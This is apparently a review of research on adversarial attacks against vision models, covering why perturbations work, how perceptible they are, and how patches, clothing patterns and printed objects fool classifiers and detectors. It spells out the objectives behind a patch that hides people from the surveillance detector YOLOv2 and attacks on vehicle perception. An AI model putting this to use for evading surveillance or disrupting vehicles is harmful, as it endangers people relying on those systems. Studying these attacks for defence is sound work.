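Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer more often between similar models, using small artificial networks whose similarity they could control. They trained pairs of networks on the same task from different random starting points. When the inputs varied independently, the two networks arranged their internal representations differently, and only 5% of attacks on one also fooled the other. This rose to 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. Real photographs contain many correlations, which may be why separately trained classifiers share so many weaknesses.

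### Rival explanations

The attacks show that damaging perturbations exist, but not why training leaves networks vulnerable to them. Three explanations imply different things about the traces a perturbation leaves.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the toaster calculation also applies to deep networks because they are close enough to linear. Engineers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. The success of a single gradient step supports this view, as does the vulnerability of simple linear classifiers, which shows that adversarial examples require neither depth nor extreme non-linearity.

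*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's assumption directly. Many networks divide their possible inputs into a large number of regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper computed where a straight line from an image to its altered version crosses from one region to another. The two images lay in different regions, and the line crossed more borders than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but the slope may change only slightly at each border, and the attack can work as long as the slope keeps roughly the same direction. A larger gap, which Stevinson and colleagues point out, is that the linear explanation does not identify which directions are sensitive.

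Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the perturbations contain real information about the label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people do not use. If some faint texture is common in photographs of cats, an attacker can add it to a photograph of a dog to push the prediction towards "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) cites the main evidence, an experiment with deliberately mislabelled pictures. The experimenters perturb a picture of a dog until a network labels it "cat", file it under "cat", and train a new network on many such pictures. The new network labels unaltered photographs correctly. The training labels look wrong to a person, so the network must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

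The universal perturbations of Huang and colleagues give this view some indirect support. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images produced perturbations that looked like such images, so the patterns reflect the training data. Other perturbations looked like buildings to people, but CLIP encoders matched them to unrelated ideas, including cheese.

A third explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A network may need to represent more features, such as "wheel" or "fur", than a layer has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in the layer and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $j$ has direction $v_j$ and activation $a_j$, the network's reading of it from the layer's output $h$ is

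$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. But suppose 100 features each overlap the "toaster" direction by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.05. The toaster reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although nothing in the picture looks like a toaster. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear example, applied to features inside the network instead of pixel values.

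Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which they could calculate the true label after any change. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, projected gradient descent found perturbations close to those the overlaps predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when every class had its own dimension.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the final scores. With two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other labels, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also raised "ship" and lowered "horse". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports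 that the networks' resistance to attack was low and roughly the same at all these widths. Giving each class more room in that layer therefore did not protect the networks, although features may still overlap in earlier layers.

Gorton and Lewis used a tool to split the activity in layers of ResNet18, an image classifier, into separate features. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. The theory predicts this increase, but the fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128. They also found that ResNet18 models trained to resist attacks were easier to split into features, which they take as a sign of less superposition, or overlap between features. According to the survey, other differences between the models could explain this, and Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features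 sometimes rose with robustness. The survey concludes that overlapping features can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that their importance in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

The three accounts are compatible. Overlapping features could determine which directions are sensitive, near-linearity could make those directions easy to find, and patterns in the data could shape both. The experiment with mislabelled pictures does not settle which accounts are correct, because Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation made of interfering but useful features would give the same result.

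Stevinson and colleagues expect that perturbations exploiting superposition will activate features in combinations that natural images do not produce. An attack detector could in principle recognise these combinations. If a perturbation instead consists of patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs, the detector may have less to find.

### How small is too small to see?

Perturbations within an L∞ budget of 8/255, which researchers often treat as safely invisible, can change what people see in a picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports examples from CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs. Attacks on an unusually resistant classifier turned a house into something that most people, like the classifier, labelled a road, and turned a picture of the sea into a mountain. Such pictures are hardly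 adversarial examples, because the person's answer has changed too.

Studies differ on how large a perturbation can be before people notice it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people were poor at spotting the smallest perturbations but much better at 8/255, and suggests that attacks of that size may be too easy to notice. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts looked at physical examples and accepted 16/255 as imperceptible by majority vote. The material and viewing conditions evidently matter as much as the size of the perturbation.

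Visibility also depends on how an attacker uses the budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks large image-and-text models, showed ten people 40 pictures and asked them to pick out the 20 most altered. All 40 had been altered with a budget of 16/255, ten by each of four methods. People picked 84% of the pictures made by one method but only about 30% of those made by each of the two least visible. In a separate test with equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, people flagged 42% of the pictures altered by the paper's own method at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, although they knew to look for alterations.

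*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the point at which people just notice a difference. None of the pixel norms matched it, and even the closest, the 3-norm, which lies between L2 and L∞, left a lot of variation. Visibility depends on what surrounds the change. The same shift of a few steps is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel or leaves, because the sky has no texture to hide it.

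*DASH* (2025) describes attacks that confine their changes to fine detail, which people see poorly, and others that measure each change by how different the colours look. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered colours and textures across the picture without keeping the norm of the change small. Viewers saw an altered picture and its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%. A rate of 50% would mean that they could not tell the altered picture from the original.

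LPIPS, a better measure than the norms, uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that it tracks people's ability to notice a change fairly well. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), the 8/255 perturbations had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels from it and resizing. By this measure, the perturbation changed a picture about as much as a trivial crop, although close inspection revealed it in a minority of pictures. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images, reports average distances of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and does not call any of them imperceptible.

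### Can a faint perturbation influence people?

People and classifiers might also respond to some of the same patterns. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by giving people very little time to look. They computed perturbations on ten image classifiers, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. A participant saw a picture of a cat, for example, for about 63 milliseconds, then a series of high-contrast patterns to cut off further processing, and then pressed a button for "cat" or "dog". The perturbation pushed classifiers towards the wrong answer. In the control pictures, the same perturbation was turned upside down, so it was equally strong but no longer matched the picture.

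*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 38 people under this design. Their error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one (a 95% confidence interval). But the budget was 32/255, large enough to notice, and some of the effect may have come from the perturbation covering useful parts of the animal, because other participants who had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still had an error rate of 13.5%, against 8.9% for the control.

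Their later experiments used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. In one, each participant saw two copies of the same photograph, perhaps of an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The participant had to choose the more cat-like copy or, in other rounds, the more truck-like one. Since neither copy showed a cat or a truck, only the perturbation could guide the choice consistently. Across 389 people and all four budgets, the choices agreed with the classifiers about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even at 2/255, they agreed 52% of the time, a small difference but unlikely to be chance.

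Earlier evidence for shared perception was more disputed. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can predict the labels classifiers give to strange pictures, including some that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak, and that it fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of pictures and possible answers. Those pictures were conspicuous, so people could make educated guesses from colour or shape. The omelette experiment is harder to explain by such guesses, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question.

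The perturbations still influence people far less than they influence machines. At 2/255, a network that had played no part in computing the perturbations picked the option the attacker intended 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. When participants had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes, even at 16/255.

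## How does a visible patch take over the prediction?

A patch takes over a prediction by making very large changes in a small region. A few large effects can outweigh many small ones when the classifier adds them up. This explains how a patch can work in a fixed position on one photograph. A sticker that works wherever it is placed has to be computed differently, and its success depends on how networks combine information from different parts of a picture.

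### Large changes in a small area

Take the linear classifier from the toaster calculation again, with 150,528 input values and weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose a patch covers 5% of the image, about 7,526 values, in a mid-grey area where every value is 0.5. The attacker raises a value to 1 if its weight is positive and lowers it to 0 if its weight is negative. Each value changes by 0.5, and the score shifts by

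$$7{,}526 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 38.$$

| | Faint perturbation | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 150,528 | 7,526 |
| Change to each value | 2/255 (about 0.008) | 0.5 |
| Shift in the score | 11.8 | 38 |
| L2 length | 3 | 43 |

A patch of 28 × 28 pixels, less than 2% of the image, would match the faint perturbation's shift of 11.8.

A visible patch can be computed in almost the same way as an imperceptible perturbation. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Give Me Your Attention* that letting a patch's pixel values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 is the same as allowing an L∞ budget of 0.5 around mid-grey. Projected gradient descent therefore works on patches too, with a much larger budget and a mask that confines the changes to one region.

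A faint perturbation can weaken the evidence for "banana" on the banana itself, but a patch beside the banana leaves that evidence intact and has to outweigh it. The advantage of a patch is that it replaces whatever it covers, so the attacker knows exactly what the classifier will receive in that region without having seen the rest of the picture.

The patch in the linear example loses its effect when it moves. Moving it one pixel to the left multiplies its values by different weights. If the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift falls from 38 to about 0.4. Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches also lost their effect when moved by one pixel.

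### One picture for many scenes

Brown and colleagues got round this by moving the patch while they computed it. They looked for the patch $p$ that does best on average:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P_{\text{target}}(A(p, x, l, t))\big].$$

The operator $A$ scales and rotates the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it over the image $x$ at the position $l$. $P_{\text{target}}$ is the classifier's confidence in the attacker's label, here "toaster", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random images, transformations and positions. The method is a variant of expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues had used to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles.

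The attacker estimates the average over every possible scene by sampling, since it can't be computed exactly. In each round, they paste the current patch onto a few random photographs at random places, sizes and angles. They then compute the gradient of the log confidence with respect to the patch's pixels, working back through the scaling and rotation, and use it to adjust the patch. Details that help against only one background tend to average out over many rounds, so the patch accumulates those that help almost everywhere.

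Because the objective uses the logarithm of the confidence, raising the confidence from 1% to 10% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 10% to 100%. The search can therefore increase the objective most in scenes where the patch is failing badly.

### How large the first patches had to be

Brown and colleagues computed a single patch to fool five ImageNet classifiers at once, then tested it at various sizes, each on 400 new images, placing it at random positions. According to Karmon and colleagues' summary, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tests. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, succeeded much less often. The computed patches look somewhat like the target class but evidently contain something that an ordinary picture of it does not.

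The patch also had some success against a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not used to compute it, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. They had not adapted its colours for printing, which may have weakened it.

Karmon and colleagues' patches covered only 2% of the image and avoided the main object. Instead of the log confidence, they maximised a difference between raw scores,

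$$M(y_{\text{target}} \mid x') - M(y_{\text{source}} \mid x'),$$

where $x'$ is the patched image, so that each step raised the target label and lowered the original one together. For universal patches, they stopped once the target label had reached 90% confidence 30 times in a row.

The smaller area made the patches less effective. On new images, the valid-pixel patches usually made the target label rank first, but they reached 90% confidence in only 28% of attempts. Success also depended heavily on the labels. The "baseball" patch worked on 98% of banana pictures and the "volcano" patch on 6%. Almost none of the patches worked on pictures of academic gowns. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square can reproduce the local texture of a baseball more easily than the overall shape of a volcano.

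Karmon and colleagues attacked a single known network and did not rotate or resize their patches, whereas Brown and colleagues' patches had to work on five networks, even when rotated or resized. The two sets of results therefore do not show that patches became five times more efficient within a month.

### Hiding a person from an object detector

An object detector poses a different problem, because the attacker usually wants it to detect nothing. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed a patch that hides whoever holds it from the detector YOLOv2. YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a score for each class, such as "person".

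They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians to find the people and pasted the patch at the centre of each box. At every step they varied its angle by up to 20 degrees, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. They then adjusted its pixels to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}.$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the picture, so the patch gains nothing by suppressing one box around a person if another survives. The other two terms prepare the patch for printing, and the weights α and β set how much they count:

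$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_{i,j} \min_{c \in C} |p_{i,j} - c|, \qquad L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}.$$

The non-printability score $L_{\text{nps}}$ adds up how far each pixel is from the nearest colour in $C$, the set of colours a printer can produce. A value of 0.95 whose nearest printable value is 0.90 adds 0.05. The total variation $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises differences between each pixel and its neighbours below ($v_{i,j}$) and beside it ($h_{i,j}$). A pixel that differs by 0.3 from both neighbours adds about 0.42, and a pixel in a uniform area adds nothing. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) justifies the two terms on the grounds that printing shifts colours and cameras have trouble capturing sharp differences between adjacent pixels. Both terms date back to the printed eyeglass frames of 2016.

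Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the attack on digitally patched test photographs, using one fixed alarm threshold.

| Patch | People still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 78% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26% |

The first figure is 100% by construction because YOLOv2's own boxes on the clean photographs were used as the correct answers. A patch of noise hid 13% of the people just by covering part of them, so most of the best patch's effect comes from its content. Lowering the "person" score did little because YOLOv2 tended to switch to another class. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 favored the class "teddy bear" over "person".

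The best patch often failed when it was off-centre. Thys and colleagues had always centred it when computing it, and averaging over random conditions makes a patch robust only to the conditions included. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, an object detector with a very different design.

Recent attacks keep the same kind of objective. For their universal patches against CLIP, Huang and colleagues optimised the mask as well as the pattern. They penalised the mask's total size and applied the total variation term to both the mask and the pattern, which favours a small, compact patch.

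### What the patch does inside a convolutional network

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so a pattern that strongly activates a filter in one corner also does so in the middle. This removes the difficulty that arose with the linear classifier. After many layers, the network has a coarse grid of feature vectors, each describing one part of the picture. Many networks average these vectors and compute the label scores from the average.

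Suppose the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 positions and each adds 1 to the "banana" score. If a patch covers nine of them, the other 40 add 40 to "banana", so each of the nine has to add more than 4.4 on average to "toaster" for it to score higher. Because the patch controls few positions, it must produce abnormally strong activations there.

In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found such activations in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They pasted patches covering 5% of the image at random places and measured how much the feature vectors changed at the centre of the patch, relative to the average length of the vectors in the clean image. This ratio rose from 1.05 in an early group of layers to 1.80, 2.98 and then 3.39 in the last group, and the change remained centred on the patch.

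The patch's effect on deep features stays near the patch because each feature depends mostly on the pixels near the centre of its receptive field, the larger area that can influence it. From this, Yu and colleagues derived that a patch succeeds only if the largest change it causes in the final layer is at least roughly 2.2 times the average length of the clean vectors. This held for 99.2% of the images they tested.

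The receptive field also sets how far a patch can reach. According to *DetectorGuard* (2021), a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along each side of the grid, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $s$ is the distance between neighbouring fields. With $p = 50$, $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, that is nine. With $r = 200$ it is 32, more than a 224-pixel image has room for, so the patch can reach every feature. *PatchGuard* (2020) draws the same conclusion as Yu and colleagues for networks with small receptive fields, where an attacker has to create a small region of abnormally high values.

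These measurements bear on an early disagreement. Brown and colleagues had suggested that training with one correct label per picture teaches a classifier to look for the most salient item, and that a patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubted this. They used gradients to find which pixels in patched images needed to change to restore the correct label. Many of the changes fell on the original object, and in some cases the patch hardly changed.

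But their test shows where a small change would most easily correct the answer, which may not be where the error came from. If the patch's activations are very strong, it may be easier to strengthen the activations for the whale than to weaken those for the baseball beside it. Yu and colleagues measured the activations directly, and their results fit Brown and colleagues' account better, at least for networks that average their features.

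### How a patch draws attention in a transformer

A vision transformer represents each tile of the picture as a list of numbers, called a token. In an attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query $q$ with each key $k_j$ and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i}}.$$

The token then receives the average of all the values, using these weights. (Real networks also scale the products $q \cdot k_j$ before this step.)

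A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. If all the products are 0, each tile has a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch raises the product for its own tile to 10, that tile's weight becomes $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 195)$, or about 99%, leaving about 1% for the other 195 tiles combined. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another. Moving a single key towards the queries can therefore give that key most of the weight for nearly every query.

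Standard attacks tend to miss this weakness because the exponentials leave the weights almost flat over much of their range. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that rewards a high product before the exponentials are applied.

In one test, each image had a patch in the top left corner that was the size of one tile, 0.5% of the picture, and was computed separately for that image. The patch reduced the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B from 85% to 0.1%, while the same attack without the attention term reduced it to 3.1%. On a version that takes larger pictures, a patch covering 0.17% of the picture reduced accuracy from 86% to 1.9%. The accuracy of the convolutional ResNet-50 fell only from 81% to 49%, although a patch in the centre might have lowered it more.

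Patches barely affected the ViT-B/16 classifier in Kumar and Agarwal's 2026 test, which seems to show the opposite. But those patches came from *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a collection made with Brown and colleagues' ensemble method, using three older convolutional networks. The test is therefore little evidence of how well transformers resist patches made for them. The patches also did more damage in noisy pictures. Impulse noise, which makes scattered pixels far too bright or too dark, raised the attack success rate from 46% to 77% on ResNet-18 and from 0.7% to 5.7% on ViT-B/16.

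Attention can also carry the effect of a patch across the whole scene. Lovisotto and colleagues tested DETR, a transformer-based object detector, on 100 photographs with a patch of 64 × 64 pixels near the top left corner. They measured average precision (AP), a standard score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds objects, and left out objects that the patch mostly covered. AP across all classes fell from 54 to 2 in the most vulnerable version of DETR tested, and from 53 to 21 in the least vulnerable. Most of the missed objects were nowhere near the patch, whereas Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to label a toaster patch "toaster" and handle the rest of the picture normally.

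### Patches that look ordinary

The smoothness and printability terms do not make a patch inconspicuous. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) notes that patches computed in the usual way still stand out, because no term in the objective rewards looking like a recognizable image.

The simplest way to disguise a patch is to start from an ordinary picture and limit how far the patch may differ from it. Brown and colleagues write this limit as an L∞ constraint, $\|p - p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty < \varepsilon$. In their experiment, they instead penalised the L2 distance from a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign.

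A second approach uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate images while another learns to tell them from real ones. PS-GAN, a method by Liu and colleagues, takes an ordinary patch and turns it into an adversarial one. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that PS-GAN also uses a map of visual attention to position the patch.

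An attacker can also take a generator $G$ that already draws convincing dogs or flowers, leave it unchanged, and search over its input $z$:

$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L_{\text{obj}}(A(G(z), x, l, t))\big].$$

The objective is the same as before, except that the patch $p$ is now $G(z)$. A colour patch of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values to adjust, while $z$ may have only a few hundred. Almost any $z$ tried during the search gives a plausible picture, but $G$ cannot produce most of the patterns that would fool the model.

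A disguised patch can at best match the strongest undisguised patch, because the disguise limits which patches the attacker can choose, and it can be much less effective. Karmon and colleagues summarize Brown and colleagues' results as showing that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to succeed as often as an undisguised one covering 10%. A sticker over a third of the picture may attract notice whatever it shows.

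Clothing offers more area for an attack. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks that cover a person's clothes, one with an unrestricted repeating pattern and one with a pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. Against a Faster R-CNN that they had trained to resist attacks, the camouflage did slightly more damage, reducing average precision to 56, compared with 60 for the unrestricted pattern. The two attacks differ in more than their appearance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disguising the pattern, but the disguise may weaken an attack only slightly when it covers a whole outfit.

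### Patches against retrained object detectors

The obvious defense against patches is adversarial training, which means pasting patches into the training pictures and retraining the model. It needs many different patches, and each takes a long time to compute. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, spent 49 hours computing a single patch against a YOLOv5 object detector. They argue that patches computed with the same objective on the same pictures exploit similar weaknesses, so a model trained on them keeps its other weaknesses.

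Their own method computes each patch on a small random sample of the pictures and uses it as the starting point for the next. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, with an average success rate of 60%, compared with 67% for the slow patch. Those rates count every object the model missed, probably including many it would have missed without a patch, since it found only about 60% of the objects in clean pictures.

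When Li and colleagues doubled the size of their training patches, the model became much less resistant to several attacks. They suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the model to learn from what remains. They instead combined small patches with a faint perturbation of at most 4/255 over the whole picture. Against the unrestricted clothing pattern, this improved average precision by 29.7 points over the best earlier defence.

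An attacker can respond to retraining by computing a new patch against the new model. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested this over five rounds of retraining with YOLOv10, using patches meant to hide people. In each round they computed one or three patches against the current model, each taking about three and a half hours, and then retrained the model with a patch on a quarter of the people in its training pictures.

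Average precision for people was 59 on clean pictures and 52 when plain grey squares covered part of some of them. The grey squares show how much precision falls just because less of the person is visible. In the simplest version of the contest, with one new patch per round, the computed patches lowered the score by another 10 points on average and by up to 16.

When each round of retraining added three new patches, the models resisted the latest patches better but resisted earlier ones less well than the previous models had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training pictures prevented this loss. New patches still worked against every retrained model, however, and patches still disrupted predictions more than the grey squares did, though by a smaller margin than before retraining.

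Bayer and colleagues also tested the patches on 21 other YOLO object detectors with no training against patches. When the retraining had included all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to do more damage to these other detectors, although the trend rose and fell from round to round. A defender who retrains may therefore push an attacker towards patches that work better on other models. Five rounds with a single class of object are too few to tell whether the attacker or the defender would eventually win.

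## Which attacks can reach a working camera system?

Most of the attacks described so far change an image file. In a working camera system, the attacker usually controls only something in front of the lens, and the picture goes through several stages before it reaches the model. Each stage can weaken the attack, but an attacker can also enter the system at several of them.

### From the scene to the decision

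The lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor. Each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue, with some random noise. The camera's software then fills in the two missing colours at each point, smooths out noise and corrects for the lighting. Compression shrinks the file by storing fine detail less exactly than broad shapes. The receiving computer resizes the frame to fit the image classifier or object detector, and a tracker may link the results from one frame to the next.

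| Stage | Where an attacker could enter | Effect on a faint perturbation | Effect on a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Prints, clothing, projected light | Printing loses small colour steps | Colours shift, but the pattern survives |
| Lens | A mark or film on the glass | Blur mixes neighbouring values | Loses fine detail |
| Sensor | Infrared or flickering light | Noise may be just as large | Noise is small beside its contrasts |
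| Colour processing | The camera's software | Noise reduction may remove much of it | Colours shift again |
| Compression | The cable, network or stored file | Loses much of its detail | Mostly survives |
| Resizing | A file made for a known resizing method | Averaging cancels part of it | Shrinks, and fails if too small |
| Classifier or object detector | The model's weights or outputs | Works if enough of it is left | Works if large enough in the frame |
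| Tracking | A false result that the system remembers | Has to work in many frames | Has to work in many frames |

Resizing can weaken an imperceptible perturbation far more than a visible patch. Suppose a camera produces frames 1,920 pixels wide, and a computer shrinks them to 640 by averaging each block of 3 × 3 pixels. If a perturbation shifts each pixel value up or down by 8 at random, the typical shift after averaging is 8/√9, or about 2.7. If the shifts alternate in a chessboard pattern, the shift after averaging is less than 1. A plain red patch 300 pixels wide shrinks to 100 pixels but stays just as red.

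Distance has a similar effect. If this camera has a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 cm wide covers about 125 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 50 metres. Resizing reduces these widths to about 42 and 8 pixels. At 50 metres, the image can show little detail of any pattern on the sign, although the sign itself is also hard to recognise.

An attacker can simulate these changes while computing a patch. Simulation predicts the effect of a printed patch's size and angle fairly well, but it is much less reliable for coloured light.

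Attackers can use projected light instead of a printed pattern. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system, which judged distance by comparing the views of two cameras, underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. The attack targeted distance estimation, so the result is not evidence about image classifiers, but it shows that other parts of a camera system can be attacked.

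### Printing and photographing a faint perturbation

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether faint perturbations still fool a classifier after being photographed. They computed perturbations for the image classifier Inception v3, printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the same classifier. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of attack method and limit on perturbation size.

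The table gives the survival rate, the share of successful attacks that still caused an error after the images were printed and photographed. Budgets are on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Budget ε | One gradient step | Repeated steps, any wrong label | Repeated steps towards the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.5% | 59.6% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 53.3% | 47.6% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 28.3% | 17.9% |

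The strongest attack on image files was the weakest once the images were photographed. At ε = 16, repeated steps towards the least likely label reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1% on the files but only to 60% on photographs of them. The single-step attack reduced it to about 36% on both. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values that a photograph does not preserve.

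High confidence on the file did not make these subtler attacks more likely to survive either. When the researchers selected images on which the attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence, the second method's survival rate at ε = 16 fell from 60% to 40%.

They also simulated some of the camera's effects separately, at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made by the first two methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, including as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks made with repeated steps, but none undid every attack.

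Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker. The phone pointed almost straight at the page, and software used printed codes in the corners to straighten each picture and crop it to its original size. An attack on a camera in a moving car would have neither advantage. The survival rates also include some mistakes that the attack didn't cause. The classifier had labelled all the selected images correctly as files, but it got between 4% and 23% of the unaltered ones wrong after they were printed and photographed.

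### Road signs and a printed turtle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that such attacks would not work on a moving car. They photographed stop signs, computed perturbations for the object detector YOLO and printed the results on A4 paper. They let the single-step attack change each pixel value by up to 51 out of 255, an easily visible amount, to give it every chance of working.

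They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which makes a small print look about as large as a real sign a few metres away. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with repeated steps. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the perturbation had almost no effect.

Distance did not always weaken the attack, however. Single-step perturbations computed for a traffic-sign classifier had a coarser pattern and worked better against YOLO from further away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 47% of the perturbed signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% of the perturbed signs and 30% of the unaltered ones. The comparison used only 30 signs.

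In a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues fixed large prints over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misidentified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and got all the others right. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would usually identify the sign correctly. The evidence on viewing angle is much thinner. It comes from one altered sign, which YOLO labelled "toilet" from one angle at a distance of about 20 cm.

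In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) accepted that standard attacks fail when the view changes, but concluded that attacks can still be a threat if they are designed to survive those changes. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimizes an attack to work on average across many simulated views. Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label in an average of 96.4% of random views of 1,000 flat images and 83.4% of views of 200 simulated 3D objects.

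"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test of two adversarial 3D-printed objects, a turtle and a baseball, each photographed 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and "turtle" in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and "baseball" in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

The two results are compatible. Lu and colleagues tested an object detector with attacks that took no account of viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues built changes of view into their attack and tested it on an image classifier whose weights they knew. Lu and colleagues had asked whether anyone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions, and the turtle is such an example for a known classifier.

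This robustness made the perturbation larger. By Athalye and colleagues' measure of colour difference, the average change to the simulated 3D objects was about 100 times as large as the change to the flat images. A perturbation that has to work from many views of a solid object therefore tends to become a visible pattern.

In December 2017, three of the four researchers who had dismissed the threat reported patterns that fooled the object detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). These patterns also needed large perturbations.

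### Inserting a perturbation after the camera

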